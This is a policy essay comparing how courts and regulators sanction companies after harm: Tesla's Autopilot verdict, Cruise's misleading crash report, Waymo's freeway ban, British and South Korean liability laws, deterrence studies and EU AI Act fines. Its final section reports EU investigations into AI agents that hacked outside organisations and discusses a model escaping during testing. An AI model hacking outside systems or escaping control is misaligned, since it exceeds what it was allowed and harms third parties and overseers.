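Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the car's speed. The driver must still watch the road and remains legally responsible, which makes the driver the obvious person to prosecute. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. The driver pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

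Reuters reported in 2022 that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation in 2021 into Tesla's claims about Autopilot, after more than a dozen crashes. By 2024 prosecutors were examining whether the company had committed securities fraud or wire fraud by misleading investors and customers about what its cars could do. They do not appear to have brought charges. Even this investigation concerned Tesla's statements about the system rather than whether the company should have sold it.

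Regulators got Tesla to make some changes without a prosecution. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers, under pressure from the vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state because the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension in early 2026.

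### The Benavides verdict

A private lawsuit may cost Tesla far more than any criminal fine has cost a maker of automated cars. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to find a phone he had dropped. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

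In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the couple's losses at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The total of about $243 million is roughly a day of Tesla's 2024 revenue.

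Tesla may pay less than the jury awarded. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and its total bill to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million, which would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the jury's award unchanged.

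The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, also took Tesla's side. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

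The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more broadly that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing, and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible in a crash for which the driver was mainly to blame. The second point is weak because the jury had already allowed for McGee's share of the blame when it made Tesla pay only a third of the losses, and a driver's carelessness does not excuse a manufacturer's own misconduct. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punishment.

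Judged only as a deterrent, the award is not obviously too large. In the expected-penalty model, a total payment of $243 million for a $43 million share of the harm is right if Tesla ends up paying in about 18% of similar cases. Nobody knows the true figure, but Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023, and a driver's admission of fault makes such cases hard for plaintiffs to win. Tesla objected, in a statement quoted by Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, that the verdict would set back safety by endangering the development of life-saving technology. This is the usual worry about overdeterrence, but it is less convincing because the award is not large compared with Tesla's revenue.

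The case also turned up evidence that no regulator or prosecutor had made public. Tesla had failed to hand over data from the crash, and when the plaintiffs' side produced it, the company said it had made an honest mistake. Civil lawsuits can expose a company's records, but this verdict came more than six years after the crash.

### Cruise's accident report

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

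Companies that test or run automated cars have to report such crashes to NHTSA. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told the regulator. In a video call the next morning, employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show it on video, but a technical fault kept that part from playing. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the accident.

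California acted first. On 24 October its DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy driverless cars, because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company then dismissed nine other senior staff.

The later fines were small. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, accepted $112,500 to settle its claim that Cruise had covered up the incident. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* also gives this figure. In September NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The accompanying order required Cruise to give the regulator a plan for improving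 its crash reporting, according to the car-buying site CarPro.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged Cruise, but no individuals, with providing a false record to influence an investigation. They used a broad offence that Congress created after the Enron scandal and that is not subject to the narrow conditions of the vehicle-safety statute. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 criminal fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that required a safety compliance programme and annual reports. Prosecutors attributed the leniency to Cruise's cooperation, its published internal investigation and the departure of the employees responsible.

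The three fines total about $2.1 million. GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than a month after the agreement. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding the service, so the crash was not the only cause. But the loss of its permits had kept Cruise's driverless cars off the road for a year while its competitors expanded. The closure left little for the prosecutors' safety programme to cover.

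### Speed and severity compared

| Case | Consequence | Time after the crash or incident | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Arizona suspends testing | 8 days | All automated testing in the state |
| Uber | Prosecutor declines to charge the company | About 1 year | None |
| Uber | Safety operator's guilty plea | 5 years 4 months | 3 years' probation |
| Tesla | Benavides verdict | 6 years 3 months | About $243 million, under appeal |
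| Cruise | California suspends permits | 22 days | All driverless operations in the state |
| Cruise | State civil penalty | 8 months | $112,500 |
| Cruise | Federal civil penalty | 12 months | $1.5 million |
| Cruise | Deferred prosecution agreement | 13 months | $500,000 |

The criminal fine on Cruise was a third of NHTSA's civil penalty and came after it. The agreement with prosecutors added an admission of guilt and the threat of a later prosecution, but the fine itself was too small to deter a company spending billions of dollars. Only the jury in Miami imposed a payment large enough to matter to a big manufacturer.

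### Permit suspension and the 2026 restriction on Waymo

Permit authorities can act quickly because they don't have to prove guilt or put a dollar value on the harm. In California, a company needs one permit from the DMV to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them. The DMV can suspend either permit immediately if it finds that the cars are an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company can contest the decision afterwards. A suspension also costs a company more as it grows, because it loses more revenue for each day its cars are off the road, while a fixed fine has less effect.

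In November 2026, the DMV used this power against Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, and that Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

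The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), but the company can still drive on city streets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo responded by pausing freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the company's two Californian markets, so California's order also changed Waymo's conduct in three other states.

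No fine or prosecution could have worked this way, because nobody had been hurt. By contrast, the main sanctions against Uber, Tesla and Cruise all followed a death or a serious injury. Unlike a full suspension, a partial restriction also lets the public keep the part of the service that the authority considers safe. But taking cars off the road does not repair their software. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California.

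A regulator's power over permits also has gaps. A private owner can use Autopilot without a DMV permit because the law treats the human as the driver. The agency could therefore threaten only Tesla's general licence to sell cars. A company can also move to a more permissive state. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber promptly took the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's cars killed Herzberg. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash.

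### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

US law mostly leaves courts to decide who is responsible after an automated car crashes. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of this in advance. The government may authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

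When an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they do not do so within a set period. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or someone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. The user-in-charge also commits an offence by setting off in a car that is obviously in a dangerous state.

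The Act transfers responsibility for the driving to a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must ensure that the car continues to meet the standard for authorisation. On journeys with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems. The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because their cars needed a person to watch the road and so could not have qualified as self-driving.

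The company takes on regulatory duties but not the driver's criminal liability. If its car breaks a traffic law, the government can order it to prevent a repeat, fine it, or vary, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. One infraction is enough to justify a suspension, and the government may also suspend on suspicion while it investigates. The Act's criminal penalties apply mainly to false or missing safety information and to cars used without authorisation or in a dangerous state.

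| Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Giving the government false or misleading safety information, withholding required information or destroying it | 5 years |
| The same, if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident that then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |
| Failing to comply with a formal demand for information | 2 years |
| Using a vehicle with no driver and no authorised, licensed oversight | 2 years; 5 if it seriously injures someone; life if it kills |
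| Using an automated car in an obviously dangerous state | 2 years; 5 if it seriously injures someone; life if it kills |

The offences of giving false information and withholding it are much easier to prove than their US counterparts, because prosecutors don't have to show that the company knew the information was false or intended to mislead anyone. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. (The offence of destroying information does require an intention to keep it from the government.) Cruise's report, which left out the dragging, would probably have met the test for these two offences, whatever its employees intended.

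Individuals can be guilty too. The government may require a company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits an offence, that person is also guilty unless they can prove their own due diligence. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The nominated person and the senior manager both appear to risk the 14-year term, since the aggravated offence applies to anyone who has committed the basic one. Nominating one person would also avoid GM's problem, where the reporting duty was spread across many employees.

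The offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight goes further than anything in US vehicle-safety law, because it punishes putting the technology into use. As with an outright ban, prosecutors mainly have to prove that the company had no authorisation. Under the Act, a company that obtained its authorisation honestly and then ran a badly designed car would face suspension and fines, but no criminal charge. Britain's general law on corporate manslaughter would still apply if someone died.

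The Act also targets marketing that could make drivers think a car drives itself when it does not. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, warns that some companies may have to rename their products.

The immunity for users-in-charge and the offences in the table are not yet in force. The official text of the Act, updated to June 2026, still marks both as prospective, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the Act to take full effect from late 2027. The government brought forward the part on permits for automated taxis and buses, which took effect on 15 May 2026. In April 2026, the minister Lightwood promised Parliament independent assessment, monitoring and enforcement of these services' safety (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). However, the May commencement left out the section on civil sanctions for breaches of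 the permit scheme (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, 2026).

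## South Korea's prison terms for managers after fatal accidents

Since January 2022, a South Korean chief executive can go to prison if a worker dies because the company neglected safety. Under the economic model, this threat makes sense where fines are too small to deter. But Korean courts have suspended about nine in ten of the prison terms, and deaths at work fell sharply only in 2026, after the government stepped up inspections.

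### What the act punishes

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) covers businesses with at least five full-time employees. It places duties on whoever represents the business and has general authority over it, or has equivalent responsibility for safety. That manager must run a safety system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, obey government orders to correct hazards, and make sure the company can comply with other safety laws. The duties also protect contractors' workers at sites the company actually controls.

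Neglecting these duties is an offence under the act only if it results in a serious accident. This means at least one death, two injuries in the same accident that each need six months of treatment, or three cases of certain occupational diseases from the same cause within a year.

| Result of the breach | Penalty for the manager | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A death | At least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both | Fine of up to 5 billion won (about $3.8 million) |
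| Serious injuries or disease | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won | Fine of up to 1 billion won |

The company has a defence if it supervised the work with due care. If the breach was intentional or grossly negligent, victims can also claim up to five times their losses.

Despite the one-year minimum, a convicted manager may not go to prison, because a judge can impose a fine instead and Korean criminal law lets judges suspend prison terms of up to three years. The government had proposed a minimum of two years or a fine of at least 50 million won, but lawmakers softened both, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accident Injuries and Occupational Diseases, Up to 7 Years Imprisonment*. They also dropped a clause that would have presumed a company caused an accident if it had broken safety rules three or more times in five years. Prosecutors therefore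 have to prove that the manager's neglect led to the death.

Even so, the act largely avoids General Motors' problem of scattered responsibility, because it gives the duty to run a safety system to the person at the top, who can't claim it was someone else's job.

The act also imposes the same penalties when a defect in a product's design or manufacture kills a member of the public. Managers can therefore be guilty over a dangerous product even if they never lied about it, which is not possible under US vehicle-safety law. The act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which clearly includes a car or a robot but probably not an AI model that customers use over the internet.

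Firms with fewer than 50 employees, and building projects worth less than 5 billion won, had two more years to prepare. The act has applied to them since January 2024, but firms with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

### Investigations, convictions and suspended sentences

Cases under the act move slowly. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, published a survey of all 1,252 cases. The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 917 of them, or 73%, were still under investigation. Courts had acquitted 10.7% of defendants and suspended 85.7% of sentences, compared with 3.1% and 36.5% in criminal cases generally.

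Jang (2026), *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* ("Nine in ten get suspended sentences even when people die in serious accidents"), is a news agency article with more recent court figures. By June 2026, trial courts had ruled on 228 defendants, including companies. They sentenced 107 to prison but suspended 98 of those terms, so only nine people had to serve time. They fined another 75 defendants and acquitted 16. The article does not explain the outcome for the other 30. Eleven of the 16 district courts that had decided such cases had suspended every prison term they imposed.

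Appeal courts upheld the original sentences of 35 of the 49 defendants whose appeals had been decided. Of the 85 managers whose convictions were final by June 2026, three had gone to prison and 77 had received suspended terms. The companies' fines averaged 98 million won (about $74,000), or 2% of the maximum.

Repeated deaths at one site don't necessarily lead to prison either. After the act took effect, five workers died at SeAH Besteel's steel plant in Gunsan. On 24 November 2026 a court gave the former chief executive and the former plant manager two-year prison sentences, both suspended for three years (Kim, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*).

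In other cases only the chief executive's subordinates are convicted. A worker at an air-cargo company in Incheon died when he was trapped between the wheel and body of a towing tractor he was repairing. Seoul Shinmun's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) reports that the court acquitted the chief executive of charges under the act but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and a team leader under older laws on workplace safety and negligence.

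The court system's sentencing commission is considering tougher sentences. It at first left the offence out of its guidelines because there were too few precedents, according to Bizhankook, a business news site. In September 2026 it discussed a draft that would set a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident and allow up to 15 years in aggravated cases. Judges could still suspend many sentences in the normal range. The commission has not set a date for adopting the draft.

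### The Aricell battery fire

On 24 June 2024 a fire at the Aricell lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreign nationals. The fire began on the second floor, where workers were inspecting and packing finished batteries, and spread quickly as batteries exploded. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between the work area and the exit.

In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years in prison, the heaviest sentence under the act. His son Park Joong-un, a senior executive, also received 15 years. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven, mainly because it had overturned some of the charges and the company had reached compensation settlements with bereaved families (Jung, 2026, *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly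 foreigners*). The Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentences on 20 October 2026, along with a fine of 800 million won for the company.

The overturned charges concerned emergency exits, which the trial court had found the son failed to provide and keep accessible. The appeals court read the regulations as requiring an emergency exit per building, not per floor, so one on the ground floor was enough, although 21 of the victims were found on the floor above. It also found no clear legal standard for emergency passageways. It upheld the father's conviction because the company's rules for assessing risk had not properly accounted for the danger of lithium explosions.

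*Bereaved families protest Supreme Court's decision* (Lim, 2026) reports that the son's longer sentence was for separate offences, including occupational negligence. The new act therefore made it possible to imprison the chief executive, but the son, an executive closer to the factory's daily operations, received the heavier punishment under older law.

Reducing sentences because of settlements weakens the act. It gives companies a reason to compensate families quickly, which has some benefit. But prison was supposed to be a penalty that companies couldn't use money to reduce for their managers, and settlements let them do that.

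### Whether fewer workers died

The labour ministry began its current count of fatal accidents in 2022, the year the act took effect. The count covers deaths that the ministry investigates for possible safety violations.

| Year | Deaths, January to September | Deaths, full year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | 644 |
| 2023 | 459 | 598 |
| 2024 | 443 | 589 |
| 2025 | 457 | 605 |
| 2026 | 366 | not yet available |

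The decline up to 2024 is weak evidence of the act's effect, because deaths were already falling before it. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) uses workers' compensation claims to show that the fatal accident rate fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, or about 6% a year. The ministry's count has no figures from before the act. The compensation figures do cover that period and show no sign of improvement, with 828 deaths in 2021 and, according to Financial News (2026), 872 in 2025. Officials attributed much of the latest rise to more approved claims for workers who aren't regular employees, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

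The delay for small firms allows a better comparison, because in 2022 and 2023 the act applied only to firms with at least 50 employees and to large building projects. Ministry figures show that deaths there fell from 256 to 244 between those two years, or 5%, while deaths at smaller firms and projects fell from 388 to 354, or 9%. If the threat of prison had quickly saved many lives, deaths should have fallen faster where the act applied. The comparison is rough, because both groups were improving anyway, a single disaster can change a year's total, and smaller firms may have been preparing for the act to cover them in 2024.

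The parliamentary researchers also found no significant fall in deaths, except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. That fall might be an early effect of extending the act, which had covered most of these workplaces for little more than a year and a half when the researchers reported. It might equally reflect the weak construction market, since deaths in construction fell by 8.9% in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, 589 Industrial Accident Deaths... 1.5% Decrease Amid Construction Slump*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) reports that deaths rose again in 2025, most sharply at small businesses.

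Deaths fell much more in 2026. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) reports a drop of 19.9% from a year earlier, with similar drops at small firms (18.9%) and larger ones (21.4%). Fatal falls decreased by 37.7%. Manufacturing was the exception, with 10.9% more deaths, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 workers.

The act did not change that year, but a new president, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and declared a "war on industrial accidents". The labour ministry also increased its supervision of workplaces. Lee credited the ministry and its inspectors for the fall, according to Seoul Shinmun's *김영훈 장관 극찬한 李대통령…“산재 감소는 노동자가 노동부 장관한 효과* (2026).

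The timing of the fall in deaths doesn't fit well with a rival explanation, that the 15-year Aricell sentence of September 2025 frightened managers. Figures in The Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026) show that deaths fell by 12% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month totals gives a fall of 34% in the third quarter, from 170 deaths to 113, after the appeals court had cut the sentence to four years.

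Inspections are the more plausible cause, but nobody has yet tested this against a comparison group, and one good year could be partly luck. When deaths rose in 2025, a labour ministry official asked the public not to "cheer or despair" over a single quarter (The Korea Times, 2025), and the same caution applies when deaths fall.

Companies' safety budgets have been growing faster than their research budgets as legal liability has increased, according to Edaily's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). The newspaper says many companies previously spent more on legal defence and compensation after accidents than on preventing them. The higher spending is evidence that managers noticed the act, though some of it may go on paperwork that would help in court.

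### How employers and unions read the record

The Korea Employers Federation reviewed the first 31 rulings, 29 of them convictions, and concluded that the law is unclear about what managers must do and how prosecutors must prove causation. The federation wants the act revised, The Asia Business Daily reports. Experts quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily say that small firms often lack the staff and money to become safer, however severe the penalty.

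Both national union confederations accused the Supreme Court of severely weakening the act in the Aricell case (Choi, 2026, *양대노총 '아리셀 대표 징역 4년' 확정에 "잘못된 사법적 신호"*). The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions said companies could learn from the ruling to settle after an accident instead of investing in safety beforehand.

Employers can cite the flat figures before 2026 as evidence that punishing managers doesn't prevent accidents. Unions can reply that South Korea has hardly tried it, since courts had imposed only nine immediate prison terms by June 2026, while about 2,700 workers had died since the start of 2022. The unions are right that so few prison terms can't show what frequent ones would achieve. But the figures improved in 2026 without frequent prison terms, which weakens the claim that such terms are necessary.

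### Britain's few convictions for corporate manslaughter

South Korea's lawmakers took Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 as a model, according to a study by the KCTU's research institute, 민주노동연구원 (2025). The British act, in force since April 2008, makes an organisation guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management's failings must be a substantial part of the breach, but the act does not require a single guilty director, as the older "directing mind" test did. The penalty is an unlimited fine. Individuals can't be guilty under the act, though prosecutors can charge them separately with gross negligence manslaughter.

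The first conviction came in 2011, when a court fined Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings £385,000 over the death of a young geologist in a collapsed trench. The act led to roughly 30 convictions in its first 15 years, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. South Korea's law led to final convictions of managers at 81 workplaces in less than four and a half years. Part of the difference is that South Korea has several times as many fatal accidents at work.

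British prosecutors have an easier option than a manslaughter charge. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, they can prosecute an employer for exposing people to risk even if nobody is hurt, and the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Courts can impose unlimited fines for this offence too. Unsafe employers can therefore be punished without a manslaughter conviction. The small number of those convictions suggests that prosecutors will rarely use a serious-sounding offence when a simpler one is available.

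Britain's rate of fatal accidents at work is among the lowest in Europe. It was already low before the manslaughter act took effect in 2008, so the act can't be the main reason.

### What studies of deterrence have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2014 systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled studies from many countries and kinds of corporate crime. The studies tested new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Some measured violations by companies, while others asked individuals whether they would break a rule in a hypothetical business situation. Laws and punishments on their own had no reliable deterrent effect. *What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Simpson and two colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. Combining several measures worked best, and regular inspections with some education for the company looked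 promising.

These reviews don't prove that punishment is useless. The studies differ greatly in quality and in what they count as an offence, and few had a good comparison group. Severe punishment of companies is also so rare that researchers have few cases to study.

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs afterwards, with no detectable loss of jobs. Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected firms would have improved anyway, but the study provides little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries.

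Penalties still seem to matter. Amelia Haviland and colleagues studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania and found that injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. Inspections without a penalty had no clear effect, and neither did inspections of the smallest and largest workplaces. The penalised firms may have had more room to improve, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. But US workplace fines are usually small, which suggests that a modest penalty can work if an inspector is likely to visit.

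Publicity may take even fewer resources. From 2009, the US workplace-safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, published in 2020, Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that cut-off. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. By Johnson's estimate, the regulator would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same reduction.

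South Korea also publicly names employers, but only after their convictions are final. In October 2026 the labour ministry named 37 workplaces, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). Years can pass between the accident and the announcement, which probably makes the publicity less effective.

### How far this applies to AI

Most fatal accidents at work have familiar causes. Falls accounted for about a third of South Korea's workplace deaths in the first nine months of 2026, and an inspector can see whether a scaffold has a guard rail. Inspectors have no comparable checklist for whether an AI model is safe to release. They could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents, but might not recognise a dangerous model. The injury reductions in California and Pennsylvania are therefore a poor guide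 to how much AI inspections would achieve.

It would also be hard to find out whether an AI safety law worked. South Korea has hundreds of workplace deaths a year, yet the effect of its act is still uncertain after nearly five years. If serious AI accidents are rare, a decade without one could mean that the law made companies more careful or that they were lucky. Researchers would have to measure conduct instead, such as whether companies delay releases after failed tests or report problems on time.

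Inspection should be easier for AI in some respects. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could visit all of them regularly, which no labour ministry can do with building sites. These companies can also afford safety staff, unlike many of the small firms where Korean workers die.

The Aricell case may be the most useful precedent for regulating an unfamiliar technology. The charges based on detailed rules about exits failed because the rules did not clearly require an exit on each floor. But the chief executive was convicted of neglecting a general duty to assess risks, even though the danger was specific to lithium batteries. Lawmakers can require a named manager to look for AI hazards that nobody has seen yet and that detailed rules therefore can't cover.

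## The EU AI Act: fines by turnover, and Italy's new crimes

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains no criminal offences. A company that breaks it faces an administrative fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and regulators can take its product off the market. Italy has gone further and made it a crime to leave required safety measures out of some AI systems. Both laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. As of early December 2026, the EU does not appear to have fined anyone under the Act, and Italy's offence took effect only on 30 September.

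### How large the fines can be

The Act separates AI systems, which are products such as a program that ranks job applicants, from general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build such products. Article 99 sets the fines for systems, and Article 101 sets the fines for models. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists four tiers of fines.

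| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a prohibited AI system (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other rules on AI systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information about a system (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

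The higher figure applies, although small and medium-sized companies face the lower one under Article 99. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the providers of general-purpose models. National authorities deal with most AI systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups. These are systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys an order.

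The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover, whichever is larger. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. Above a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is always 3%, or about 11 days' turnover. That is much more than Boeing's criminal penalties, which came to less than two days' revenue, but it may still be too little to deter violations. If the €50 billion company has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty is €150 million, or about one day's turnover. A violation that adds more than that to its profits would still be profitable on average.

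Losing access to the market could cost much more. Suppose the same company earns €10 billion a year from selling one model in Europe. If it were ordered to withdraw the model, its lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days.

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. To set the amount, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made, for example by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Article 99 lists more factors for AI systems, including the number of people affected, the profit from the breach, and whether the company reported it.

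### Which powers apply now

The 2026 amendments postponed the longest part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and they added a new prohibition.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as some kinds of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
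| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

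The Commission can now demand documents from model providers, test their models and order them to reduce risks, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may ask for the same access to a model that the provider's own employees have, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and may require the provider to stop logging what the testers do. Before it fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

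The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a provisional finding of a breach. This power is similar to the California DMV's power over robotaxi permits, but using it would be a far bigger decision because it could affect customers in 27 countries.

So far the AI Office has only asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU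 was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market, so a model that escapes during a test may fall outside the rules, even if it does more damage than one on sale. The companies could contest any fine on this ground, and only the EU's courts could settle the question.

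In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to check what companies claim about their own models.

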